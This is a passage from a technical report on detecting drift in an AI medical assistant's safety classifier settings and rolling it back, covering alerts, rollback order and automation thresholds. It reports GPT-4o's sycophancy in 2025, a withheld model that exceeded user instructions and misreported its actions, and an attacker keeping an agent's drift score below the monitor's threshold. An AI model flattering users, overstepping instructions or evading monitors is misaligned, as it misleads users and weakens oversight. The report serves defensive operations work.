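Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the rule in a simulation of 17 agents, using random vectors instead of a real language model. They made one agent fail and added drift to its vectors and to those of the six agents that depended on it. All seven scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times δ, well above the level for quarantine. The other ten stayed below δ. No agent scored in the range that triggers human review, so the simulation didn't test the stage that distinguishes this rule from a single threshold. The simulation shows that the monitor can do the easy task of separating large, artificial drift from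 none.

The simulation is more informative about setting δ. A common method splits the validation samples into two halves and measures how much they differ. With this method, about 90% of normal agents in the riskiest tier exceeded a threshold meant to flag 5%, because an average of 100 live samples varies more than an average of 250. Calculating δ with the same sample sizes as the live comparison fixed the problem.

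They acknowledge other limits. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, and an attacker who knows the baseline could change the agent's behaviour while keeping D below δ. The false-alarm rate may not hold if live work differs from the validation tests.

For the medical assistant, the two-stage approach suits evidence that could have an innocent explanation, such as a fall in the hourly number of blocked messages. A threshold of 0.85 with no matching approval needs no preliminary review, because the mismatch is already certain. Narayanan and Nagaraj make a similar distinction, since their framework suspends an agent at once if the hash of its system prompt doesn't match the registered one. Their two-day deadline would be too long for a possible filter failure, because a threshold of 0.85 across the whole service would let through 300 extra harmful requests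 in that time.

### Severity and routing

The urgency of an alert depends on whether the change weakens a protection, how much traffic it affects, and whether the logs still work. The company could rank unauthorised changes like this:

| Unauthorised change | Likely effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised to 0.85 on every surface | 150 extra misses a day | Call the on-call engineer |
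| Threshold raised to 0.85 on the staff tool | About 2 extra misses a day | Investigate within a few hours |
| Threshold lowered to 0.50 on the website | More harmless users turned away | Investigate the same day |
| System prompt edited | Unknown until someone reads the edit | Call the on-call engineer |
| Request logging turned off | Can't be measured | Call the on-call engineer |

A change that makes a setting stricter is usually less urgent than one that loosens it, but a threshold of 0 on the website would block all 200,000 daily requests. Even a harmless unauthorised change needs an explanation, because it shows that someone can bypass the approval process. An attacker might start with a small change to see whether anyone notices.

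Loss of logging is a high-priority alert because it hides the effects of any other change. If one account turns off logging and then raises a threshold, the alert should also go to the security team, since an attacker may control the account. FedRAMP's audit page lists an optional control that shuts down or restricts the service when logging fails, unless another log is available. If its logging failed, the medical assistant could show only its fixed safety information.

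Any change to alerts or logs should trigger an alert to someone whose contact details and alert rules the person making the change can't edit. In the medical assistant's company, the platform team can edit the alert rules, so notice of any edit should go to the clinical safety office through an account that the platform team can't access. The system should send this notice before the edit takes effect, while the old route still works. When someone replaces the recipient of an alert, the notice should go to the previous recipient, because an attacker would control the new address. The clinical safety office could also turn off its own alerts, so the platform team should be notified of any change to them.

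### What an alert should contain

A responder needs enough information to act without first searching several systems. FedRAMP's audit page requires a log entry to establish what happened, when, where, from what source and with what outcome, and who was involved. An alert also needs the approved value, the likely harm and the actions open to the responder. For the threshold that the engineer applied to the wrong surface, it could contain:

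| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Website threshold raised from 0.70 to 0.85 (looser) |
| Time | Changed at 3:10 p.m.; last confirmed correct at 3:05 p.m. |
| Author | On-call engineer's account; no software agent involved |
| Closest approval | Same value and time window, but for the toxicology services |
| Reach | All website traffic, 200,000 requests a day; about 1.25 extra misses an hour |
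| Logs | Working; one score recorded for every request |
| Permitted action | Restore 0.70 without further approval |
| Contact | Head of clinical safety; security team if the engineer denies making the change |

The approval that most closely matches the change is often the most useful item in the alert. Here it suggests a simple mistake, but if no similar approval existed, that would point to something more serious. The alert should link to users' messages instead of including them, since it may pass through an outside supplier's phone or messaging service.

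The permitted action matters most at night, when the on-call engineer might otherwise spend an hour looking for someone authorised to restore the threshold.

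## Rollback and when to automate it

An engineer who finds a weakened protection can restore it in several ways, which differ in speed and in what else they change. The medical assistant's staff could choose among these:

| Method | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one value | Return the website's threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 | The old value may not suit settings that have changed since |
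| Restore a whole tested set | Return every setting to an earlier configuration version | Good changes made since then disappear too |
| Switch a feature off | Disable a drug-interaction lookup that returns wrong data | The model may answer from memory instead |
| Fail closed | Show only fixed safety information | About 700 people a minute get no answer from the model |
| Repair forward | Write, test and release a new version | It takes longest, and the new version may have its own faults |

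A rollback restores either one value or the whole approved set. Restoring one value is enough if nothing else has changed since the last approved set. For example, if an engineer applies the toxicology services' threshold to the website by mistake, returning the website's threshold to 0.70 recreates a configuration that the company has tested. If the system prompt and the classifier have changed too, restoring only the threshold would produce an untested combination, so staff should restore the whole set.

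A rollback can also cover only part of a service. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a study of software modules for robots, distinguishes between removing a faulty new version immediately, returning it to testing, and confining it to lower-risk environments. The medical assistant's staff could similarly keep a doubtful prompt on the internal staff tool while restoring the old one for the public.

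### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used two of these methods in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates, and The Decoder (2025) reports which users got the old version back first.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
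|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version; paying users are due to get it later that day |

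OpenAI used the prompt change, a forward repair, to reduce much of the harm quickly. Since the flattery came from training, an instruction could counteract it but couldn't remove it from the weights. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them had the faulty version for up to five days.

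OpenAI had approved the update, so this wasn't drift. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes may together have caused the fault.

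OpenAI then promised to let concerns about personality, reliability, deception and hallucination block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, let some users opt in to an early trial, and announce small updates more fully. In October 2025, it added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Tests had found that it could exceed a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The decision is consistent with the promises of 2025, but doesn't prove that they led to it. Stopping a model before release also avoids the need to roll it back.

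### A rollback in order

Suppose version 64 of the medical assistant's configuration raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 by mistake and has reached 30 of the 40 servers. Staff should first stop the release so that the other ten servers stay at 0.70. They also need to stop any program that could write the bad value again.

On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file crashed software across the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. A database query generated the file every five minutes, and the file was bad only when the query ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated. Cloudflare reported that its network kept recovering and failing again. The same test could succeed at 11:35 UTC, fail at 11:40 and succeed at 11:45, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

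Cloudflare's engineers had to stop the automatic generation of the file, deploy a known-good version by hand and restart the affected software. They confirmed the cause by 14:24, and most services were stable by 14:30, but full recovery took until 17:06, CyberInsider reports. In 2026, Cloudflare completed work to prevent a repeat, including a new tool for safer configuration changes.

Before restoring anything, the medical assistant's staff should save each server's loaded settings, because a restart can erase them from memory. They also need the change records and the request logs. They can search the logs for every message that scored at least 0.70 and still passed, to find conversations that may need follow-up. When OpenAI's monitoring stops a developer's agent, OpenAI similarly advises the developer to preserve request and response IDs, tool calls and their own application's records.

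The next task is to choose the last known good configuration, the most recent complete one that passed its safety tests in production. It isn't always the previous version:

| Version | History | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Current version, with the threshold at 0.85 | No |
| 63 | Ran for 20 minutes, too briefly to complete its tests | No |
| 62 | Passed its tests and ran for three weeks | Yes |
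| 61 | Passed its tests, but testers later found a way around its system prompt | No |

Staff should then check that version 62 still works with the systems around it. It may require a classifier that the supplier has since withdrawn, or lack instructions for a tool that the company has added. Qin and colleagues' system similarly checks, before it activates an upgrade, whether the old version can still load, whether the fallbacks still work, and whether the monitor can still recognise known failures. If staff make these checks before every release, they can cancel any release that they would be unable to roll back.

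Restoring in stages protects against a bad rollback. The company could restore version 62 on one server, test it for two minutes, then extend it to ten servers and finally to the rest. If this takes ten minutes, fewer than one extra harmful request gets past the classifier on average. If the restored file crashed all 40 servers at once, about 7,000 requests would fail in the same ten minutes. But staging can be too slow. If the affected servers returned to 0.70 steadily over 24 hours, about 56 extra harmful requests would get through.

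After each stage, staff send probes through every surface and check the request logs for the threshold that was applied. They should keep probing after the first good result, because some faults are intermittent. If a fault like Cloudflare's gave a good file half the time, three good files in a row would happen by chance one time in eight, and seven in a row, over 35 minutes, less than one time in 100.

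Finally, staff have to keep the bad value from returning. They correct the stored file so the next restart doesn't reload 0.85, and they block version 64 in the release system. If someone made the change without permission, the security team should disable the account they used before anyone restores the setting.

### When the earlier version is unsafe

Version 61 was acceptable when the company approved it, but returning to it now would reopen a weakness that attackers may know about. An old version can also become unsafe because its prompt predates a warning about a drug or its tests predate a new kind of attack.

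OpenAI said the GPT-4o version it restored in April 2025 was more balanced, but in August Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* called the model's tone "sycophantic". The rollback had probably reduced the sycophancy without removing it.

A minimum permitted version prevents a rollback to a configuration that staff know is unsafe. Each of the medical assistant's servers could store 62 as the minimum and reject any lower version, even one with a valid signature. The company would raise the minimum whenever it found a serious weakness in an older version, and two people would have to approve lowering it. Servers should store the minimum outside the configuration, since a rollback could otherwise restore an old minimum along with the old settings.

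A single minimum works only if later versions are at least as safe as earlier ones. If version 63 has a weakness that version 62 lacks, the company also needs a list of blocked versions. Raising the minimum too soon can leave staff with no permitted version to roll back to. Suppose version 65 fixes a weakness in all earlier versions, and the company immediately makes 65 the minimum. If 65 then fails, staff can only fail closed or repair forward. They can avoid this by adding the same fix to version 62 and testing the result before they raise the minimum.

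### What rollback cannot undo

Restoring the medical assistant's settings changes how it handles new requests but leaves behind much of what the bad configuration produced:

| What remains | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers already sent | A user has read a lethal dose | Contact the user, if possible |
| Actions already taken | A tool has changed a prescription | Correct the record and tell the clinic |
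| Cached answers | The app reuses an answer written under the bad prompt | Delete answers stored since the change |
| Agent memory | A saved note tells the model to skip warnings for this user | Restore an earlier copy of the memory |
| Open sessions | A conversation still contains the bad instructions | Start a new session |

Staff can only try to limit the harm from answers already sent. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, the faulty GPT-4o reassured people even when they said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI could restore the old model within a day, but it couldn't withdraw advice that people had already followed.

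*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which software can always cut back, from the changes the agent has made to the outside world. Some actions, such as looking up a drug interaction, change nothing. Others can't be exactly reversed, but a further action can make the result acceptable, as when a clinic corrects a prescription and calls the patient. If the patient has already taken the wrong dose, no later action can undo that.

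An agent may also keep acting after staff think it has stopped. OpenAI warns that a monitoring alert marking a request as paused means only that OpenAI registered a block. The developer still has to check whether the work stopped and review any changes already made.

Memory is easier to restore because it consists of data. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's entire long-term memory after every write, so a user can return to any earlier one. The rewind function in ADK, a toolkit for building agents, restores only the data of one session and leaves data shared across a user's sessions unchanged. Neither can undo effects in outside services.

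Restoring the outside world but not the agent's context can cause new mistakes. If staff return a prescription to 20 milligrams while the agent's notes still list 50, the agent may act on the wrong figure. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) addresses this by rolling back claims about the abandoned state along with the state itself, while keeping general lessons from the failed attempt.

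Remnants can also survive on the model's servers, which save time by keeping intermediate calculations from text the model has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new requests no longer contained the discarded text. This shows that deleting text from a conversation may not remove its influence, though the result isn't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. A complete rollback also has to clear these stored calculations.

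Few agent systems can do all this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability". In most of the systems it covers, someone who finds a bad memory entry cannot identify which decisions it affected. An operator can prepare by recording the configuration version with every action, cached answer and memory entry. Staff could then search for everything produced under version 64. Queuing outside actions for checking before they take effect also reduces the number staff have to repair later.

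### How often rollback succeeds

Qin and colleagues tested rollback on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They activated upgraded versions of its skills and then added sensor noise, delayed movements, unfamiliar conditions, or all three. In five runs of 48 attempts each, 79.6% of rollbacks returned the robot to a safe, working state, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points between runs. The success rate was similar for every disturbance, from 78.3% to 81.7%.

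They also estimated that the success rate would fall to 58.3% if the system didn't check before an upgrade that it could recover from it, and to 52.1% without monitoring afterwards. They calculated both figures from records of the full system. When they reran the simulation without monitoring, the results were within two percentage points of the calculated ones. They didn't rerun it without the recovery check, so that figure is less certain.

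Restoring a number on a server is much simpler than moving a robot arm, which can fail in the middle of a movement. Rollback of a filter threshold may therefore succeed more than 80% of the time. The simulation can't show how much more, but it does give operators a good reason to rehearse rollbacks. Even after 20 rehearsals without a failure, the medical assistant's true rollback failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

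### The case for automation

Software can restore a setting in about a minute, while an on-call engineer may take half an hour. If the medical assistant's classifier stopped working entirely, about 40 more harmful requests an hour would reach the model. About 20 would get through before an engineer restored the setting, compared with fewer than one if software restored it.

Automatic rollback already runs in commercial systems. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen et al., 2026) describes how Meta gradually withdraws some of the data used by its advertising models, usually by 1% or 2% a day, through settings applied while the models run. If performance measures cross set limits, the system can pause or reverse the change. Staff can also reverse it by hand. Both kinds of reversal restore the old data immediately, without retraining. Meta has used the system for 275 kinds of data.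 This is good evidence that automatic rollback can work at scale, but advertising performance is much easier to measure continuously than missed requests for lethal doses.

Automation can also make a fault worse, for example by switching repeatedly between two versions. Suppose a program replaces the medical assistant's new classifier with the old one whenever the service blocks more than 0.6% of requests. The old classifier blocks 0.3%, so the alarm clears and the program reinstalls the new one, which starts the cycle again. If each classifier runs for ten minutes at a time, the service switches 144 times a day and uses the faulty classifier for half the day.

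Engineers can reduce switching with hysteresis, which means setting different limits for starting and ending a response. If the share of blocked requests moves between 0.58% and 0.62%, a program with a single limit of 0.6% will switch repeatedly. A program that rolls back above 0.6% and clears the alarm only below 0.4% would switch once. But hysteresis doesn't solve the problem of the two classifiers, because the old one blocks 0.3% of requests, which is below both limits, so rolling back to it clears the alarm. The program also needs a hold that prevents the new classifier from being restored until someone has fixed it.

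### Holds and the retraining study

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested such holds for model versions rather than settings. Their program monitors a model for falling accuracy and can retrain it, alert staff or return to an earlier version. It retrains only if it has detected a change in the data, has correct answers for at least 70% of recent examples, and has measured a large enough loss of accuracy. Otherwise, it alerts staff.

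Each retrained model first handles 20% of the traffic and then all of it, while the old model stays ready. The program rolls back to the old model if the new one performs clearly worse, if the incoming data is corrupt, or if the correct answers needed to judge the new model don't arrive in time.

After a rollback, retraining stays off for a period that depends on the cause. If the data was corrupt, the pause lasts until 200 consecutive records are clean or a long time limit expires. If the new model was simply worse, the pause is shorter, and a severe loss of accuracy can end it early.

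In the planned test, this design did no measurably better than a fixed hold of 5,000 records. The fixed hold began too early, after an unrelated rollback, and ended before the real change in the data arrived. The researchers then built a second test with the timing they had intended. In all 30 runs, the fixed hold was still blocking retraining when the change arrived, whereas the hold tied to the cause had ended 146 records earlier. Accuracy was 62% with the fixed hold and 67% with the other. Because the researchers designed the second test to produce this situation, it shows that a fixed hold can fail this way, but not how often.

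For the medical assistant, this supports holding a faulty configuration until staff have fixed the cause, instead of trying it again after an hour.

### Conflicting controllers and emergency changes

Two programs can also overwrite each other's changes. Suppose one lowers the medical assistant's threshold to 0.60 during a surge of harmful requests, while another restores the approved file's value of 0.70 every three minutes. Each program's log would show only successful changes, but the filter would keep changing for users. To prevent this, the company can let only one program write each setting and have other programs send it their requests. The company can also alert staff if a setting changes more than three times in an hour.

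The most dangerous failure of automatic rollback is removing an emergency protection. If an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.50 during an attack, a program that enforces the baseline could raise it back to 0.70 within minutes. Similarly, a program that always restored the approved prompt would have deleted the instructions OpenAI added on the night of 27 April 2025, unless staff had registered them as an exception. Staff should therefore record a tightening as an emergency exception too, and the program should check for exceptions before it acts.

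### A rule for automatic restoration

A simple comparison can help decide when software should act alone. Let p be the chance that a detected change is harmful. Let H be the harm done while the service waits for a person, and C the cost of reversing a change that was actually good. Waiting has an expected cost of p × H, since it does damage only if the change is harmful. Immediate restoration has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since it does damage only if the change is good. Software should therefore restore the old value when

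p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

| H compared with C | Restore automatically if p is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 25% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |

If leaving a harmful change in place would do ten times as much damage as an unnecessary rollback, software should roll the change back automatically even when it is probably harmless. Anthropic similarly rolled back a change to Sonnet 4 as a precaution in 2025.

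The medical assistant's figures give an example of such a ratio. Each hour, a threshold of 0.85 on every surface lets through about 6 extra harmful requests and avoids about 60 wrongful blocks. If the company considers one missed harmful request as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, H is ten times C however long the wait lasts, and the limit is 9%.

The company can estimate p from past alerts. In the earlier example of a detector restricted to safety-critical settings, 14% of alerts were real when unauthorised changes occurred twice a month. If all the unauthorised changes were harmful, the company should restore settings automatically. When the same detector examined every change, only one alert in 300 was real, so automatic restoration would mostly have reversed good changes.

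Some reversals also have a fixed cost. Suppose restoring the threshold restarts the servers and interrupts open conversations, which the company considers as bad as 60 wrongful blocks. The limit then depends on how quickly a person can respond:

| Wait for a person | Restore automatically if p is above |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 56% |
| 1 hour | 16% |
| 8 hours | 10% |

The same alert could therefore go to an engineer at noon and trigger an automatic restoration at 3 a.m.

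The rule assumes that restoration always works. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, it succeeded only 79.6% of the time. At that rate, it would prevent 79.6% of the harm, and the 9% limit would rise to about 11%. The limit would rise further if a failed rollback also took the service offline.

Operators can easily underestimate C. Sadeghian and colleagues compared policies on 13 datasets, scoring each policy by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the loss from one wrong prediction, removing both the trial stage and rollback improved the score on 11 of the 13 datasets. The safeguards had rejected many retrained models that would have done better than the old ones. Even on data corrupted specifically to test rollback, simpler policies that always installed the retrained model scored higher.

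The full system did better when the penalty for retraining was high. On four of the 13 sets, it beat three simpler policies at once within a range of penalties. On one of them, the range ran from about 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining. These results show that reversing good changes can do harm, but not that a safety filter should do without rollback, because the study counted every wrong prediction equally, whereas one answer about a lethal dose can do far more damage than one wrongly blocked question.

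Users may also object to losing a version they like. Just over 24 hours after saying in August 2025 that GPT-5 would replace its earlier models, OpenAI announced that it would bring back GPT-4o, Futurism reports. Such objections count against a rollback, but they don't justify keeping an unsafe version.

### Weakening and strengthening changes

The rule gives very different limits for changes that weaken a protection and changes that strengthen it, because H and C measure different kinds of damage. When a change weakens a protection, waiting lets harmful requests through, and a mistaken reversal blocks harmless users. When a change strengthens it, the two kinds of damage are swapped.

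Suppose that at a threshold of 0.50, the medical assistant's classifier catches 98% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Compared with 0.70, it catches 30 more harmful requests a day and turns away about 8,000 more harmless users. With one missed harmful request still equal to 100 wrongful blocks, and no fixed cost of reversal, the limits are:

| Unapproved change | Limit on an ordinary day | Limit during an attack with ten times as many harmful requests |
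|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised from 0.70 to 0.85 | 9% | 1% |
| Threshold lowered from 0.70 to 0.50 | 27% | 79% |

During an attack, the company should reverse a change that weakens the filter even if it only slightly suspects a mistake, but keep a change that strengthens the filter unless it is very probably a mistake. Strengthening is also probably less likely to be a mistake, since an engineer who tightens a filter during an attack usually has a good reason. An answer about a lethal dose also can't be taken back, whereas a wrongly blocked user can ask again or call a pharmacist.

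The company could therefore let software reverse unapproved weakenings immediately and leave unapproved strengthenings, except extreme ones, for a person to review. A threshold of 0, for example, would turn away nearly a million harmless users a day to catch 50 more harmful requests, so the limit on an ordinary day would be only about 0.5%. Software should reverse extreme strengthenings too, but it can set the threshold to 0.60, the strictest approved value, in case someone had a reason to tighten the filter.

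## How this differs from ordinary change management

In ordinary change management, someone proposes a change, other people assess and approve it, and staff carry it out. An AI operator needs this process too, because it produces the approvals that the baseline records. But the process can miss drift, which often happens without anyone requesting a change.

### The ordinary process

Suppose clinicians who use the medical assistant's staff tool complain that it blocks their questions about overdoses, and they ask for a threshold of 0.85. Under the process that Johnson and colleagues describe, the request would go through nine steps:

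1. The clinicians request the change.
2. Staff record the request so that they can track it.
3. Staff decide whether it needs formal control. Some routine changes are exempt or approved in advance, but this one isn't.
4. Someone with the right expertise analyses its effect on security.
5. Staff test it.
6. A configuration control board approves or rejects it.
7. An authorised engineer applies it, updates the documentation and tells the users.
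8. Staff verify that the engineer applied it correctly.
9. Staff close the request.

Verification matters because a change that passed its tests can still cause harm if someone applies it badly. At least one person independent of the requester has to vet each change. The board may have only two members for a small system but should have at least three for a high-impact one. A supplier can explain its product to the board but doesn't get a vote.

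NIST SP 800-53 covers ordinary change management with two controls. CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change need control, review each proposal, record the decision and monitor the work that follows. CM-4 requires it to analyse each change's effects on security and privacy before making it. An enhancement, CM-4(2), requires staff to check afterwards that the affected protections still work. FedRAMP's baselines include CM-4 for Classes B, C and D, but CM-3 only for C and D.

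The impact analysis has to include temporary effects. Johnson and colleagues note, for example, that upgrading a database that supports auditing may stop the auditing during the upgrade. Similarly, an upgrade to the medical assistant's log storage could leave an hour of conversations unrecorded even if the new storage works perfectly.

Metro State University's *Change Enablement* describes three types of change in ITIL 4, a widely used guide to running IT services. Standard changes are routine, low-risk and authorised in advance. Staff assess normal changes in proportion to their risk, and make emergency changes as soon as possible. ITIL 4 also encourages organisations to let colleagues or automated tests approve changes, so that work doesn't wait for a board. This saves time, but it relies on staff classifying changes correctly. If the medical assistant's company classed all prompt edits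 as standard, an engineer could delete the sentence about emergencies without a new assessment.

### Point-by-point comparison

| | Ordinary change management | Drift control |
|---|---|---|
| What it governs | Proposed changes | The actual state of the live service |
| What starts it | A request | A difference from the baseline |
| Main question | Do we want this change, and is it safe enough? | Does every protection still work? |
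| Usual time scale | Days or weeks before a change | Minutes or hours after one |
| Assumption about people | They follow the process | Someone may have made a mistake, avoided the process or hidden a change |
| Main evidence | The request, analysis, test results and approval | Live settings, request logs and probe results |
| When it ends | When staff close the request | When the company retires the service |

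In ordinary change management, a board learns about a change because someone submits it, and Johnson and colleagues point out that only access restrictions stop people from making changes outside the process. Drift control therefore has to use evidence that the person who made the change couldn't alter, rather than rely on anyone's account of what they did.

Change approval also requires test results that drift detection doesn't. Before approving a threshold of 0.85, the board needs to know how many harmful requests the classifier will miss at that value. To find drift, a program only has to compare the server's value of 0.85 with the baseline's 0.70. It can finish in seconds because it doesn't have to establish whether 0.85 would be acceptable.

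A difference between the baseline and the live service can also mean that the baseline is wrong. Johnson and colleagues describe a technician who installs a patch but forgets to update the baseline. A scan then reports a difference, although the patch may be what the organisation wanted. If so, the remedy is to update the baseline, which their list of possible responses includes alongside rolling back a change.

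### One change through both processes

Suppose the board approves 0.85 for the staff tool. The tool handles 14,000 requests a day, so each day the change lets through about two extra harmful requests and avoids about 21 wrongful blocks. All the users are identified clinicians, and the board judges that a missed harmful request does little damage there. Two weeks later, developers rebuild the public website using the staff tool's code and copy its settings file by mistake.

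| Day | Event | Change management | Drift control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | The board considers the clinicians' request | Staff analyse, test and approve 0.85 for the staff tool | The baseline still requires 0.70 or less everywhere except for the toxicology services |
| 6 | An engineer changes the staff tool | Staff verify the change and close the request | The baseline now allows 0.85 on the staff tool, so the value matches |
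| 20 | Developers launch the rebuilt website | The board has approved a new page design, and staff close that request too | The website applies 0.85, but its approved range is 0.60 to 0.70 |

By day 20, the company has completed two approved change requests, and the filter on its website, which receives 200,000 user requests a day, is weaker. Nobody asked to change the website's threshold, so the change records contain no request that staff could have rejected. The filter now misses 30 more harmful user requests a day.

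If the company checks settings hourly and restores them within 15 minutes, the fault lasts about 45 minutes on average and lets through about one extra harmful request. If it relies instead on a review of the website's settings 90 days later, about 2,700 get through.

Staff should return only the website to 0.70, because restoring the whole configuration from before day 6 would also undo the approved change to the staff tool.

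### An approved loosening: Fable 5's biology classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic deliberately made a protection less strict. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Requests that a classifier flagged went to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic expected the blocking to frustrate legitimate users, but it chose a broad filter because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

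Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data created from the revised rules. It checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and "dual-use" research, which could serve good or harmful purposes. The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Users can now get more help with lab results and symptoms, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

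This is much better evidence for loosening a filter than a count of complaints, because Anthropic tested both what the classifier should allow and what it should still block. But its announcement gives a figure only for the reduction in fallbacks, so outsiders can't calculate how many more harmful requests, if any, the new classifier misses.

Such a change calls for a new baseline. A program that still used the launch baseline would report the new classifier as drift, and an automatic rollback would restore thousands of needless blocks. A rollback would make sense only if later tests showed the new classifier missed dangerous requests that the old one caught.

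The monitoring has to change at the same time. A probe about an ordinary lab result was previously expected to trigger a fallback, but now Fable 5 should answer it. An alarm on the number of blocked requests also needs a new baseline, because an 85% drop could otherwise look like a failed filter.

### Does drift control need a separate function?

Some would argue that drift control is only change management done properly, and the official texts give this view considerable support. NIST includes "unscheduled or unauthorized changes" in the scope of CM-3. Enhancement CM-3(7) requires organisations to review changes for any that were unauthorised, and CM-3(5) requires an automatic response to unauthorised changes to the baseline, such as an alert or a halt to some functions. Johnson and colleagues treat monitoring as the last of four phases in a single process, after planning, setting up configurations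 and controlling changes.

Johnson and colleagues write that unauthorised changes may come from accidents, attacks, errors in carrying out a change, slow updates to the baseline, or people who don't know about the process or think it doesn't apply to them. Apart from attacks, most of these are weaknesses in the change process or in how people follow it. They recommend redesigning the process, tightening access and training staff. In the website example, a good impact analysis would have covered which settings the developers were copying, and proper verification after launch would have found the 0.85.

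Separating drift detection from change management can also create problems. If one team approves changes and another enforces an older copy of the baseline, the second team's software may undo those changes.

One reason to have a separate team detect drift is that some changes never go through change management. In May 2025, for example, an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt without the required review. If the people who run the process also look for its failures, they may check only the records it produced. An insider on that team could also hide a change from both approval and drift detection.

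Even honest people will miss some effects of a change. Suppose the medical assistant's company makes 40 safety-critical changes a day, or 1,200 a month, and 5% of them, or 60, have an unexpected effect on another surface. If impact analysis finds nine out of ten of those effects, six a month still reach users. More careful analysis would reduce that number, but somebody has to look at the live service to find the rest.

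Coverage gaps are weaker evidence for a separate drift team. Neither a change board nor a baseline comparison would have found the gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, so that case supports counting traffic, regardless of which team does it.

Formal requirements don't guarantee that change management includes drift detection and rollback. FedRAMP doesn't include CM-3(5) or CM-3(7) in any of its baselines. It includes CM-6(2), which covers responding to unauthorised changes to settings, only in the Class D baseline. All three classes include CM-6 itself, which requires organisations to monitor and control changes to settings, so a provider has to do some monitoring. However, CM-3 alone doesn't require it to search regularly for changes that nobody requested.

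Drift detection and change management should share a single baseline, updated whenever the board approves a change, since two versions would cause constant false alarms. But someone outside the team that makes the changes should run the checks and receive the alerts. A small company wouldn't need a new department for this. The head of clinical safety could receive the alerts from an automatic checker that the engineers can't edit.

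### The cost of delay

Careful change management takes time, and waiting can be dangerous when the change fixes a security flaw. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency and several large US banks suffered outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly implemented security patches. AI models had been finding flaws quickly, and staff were rushing to fix them before attackers could use them. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

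People in the industry disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, called it a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. If he is right, the missing step was the impact analysis that CM-4 requires. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agreed that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. But he considered the disruption a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs, and expected it to ease as companies fix the underlying flaws.

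The outages show that skipping tests can do serious damage, but whether a company should test first still depends on how many people are already exploiting the flaw. Suppose a flaw lets users bypass the medical assistant's classifier, and testing the patch would take four hours. Installing it untested has a 5% chance of causing a two-hour outage, which would turn away about 83,000 requests, so the expected loss is about 4,200 requests. As in the earlier rule for automatic restoration, the company considers one missed harmful request as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, and it counts a request lost in an outage as one wrongful block.

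| Extra harmful requests getting through each hour | Harm from waiting four hours, in wrongful blocks | Harm from an untested patch, in wrongful blocks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (few users know about the flaw) | 1,600 | 4,200 | Test first |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,200 | Nearly equal |
| 40 (everyone uses it) | 16,000 | 4,200 | Patch now |

The company can often improve on both options by patching one server first, which limits the damage if the patch fails.

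Restoring a drifted setting usually avoids this dilemma because it returns the service to a state that the company has already tested and approved, such as the website's threshold of 0.70. A new patch puts the service in a state that nobody has tested. An engineer can therefore reasonably restore a setting in minutes without asking the board, but a new setting should normally wait for review.

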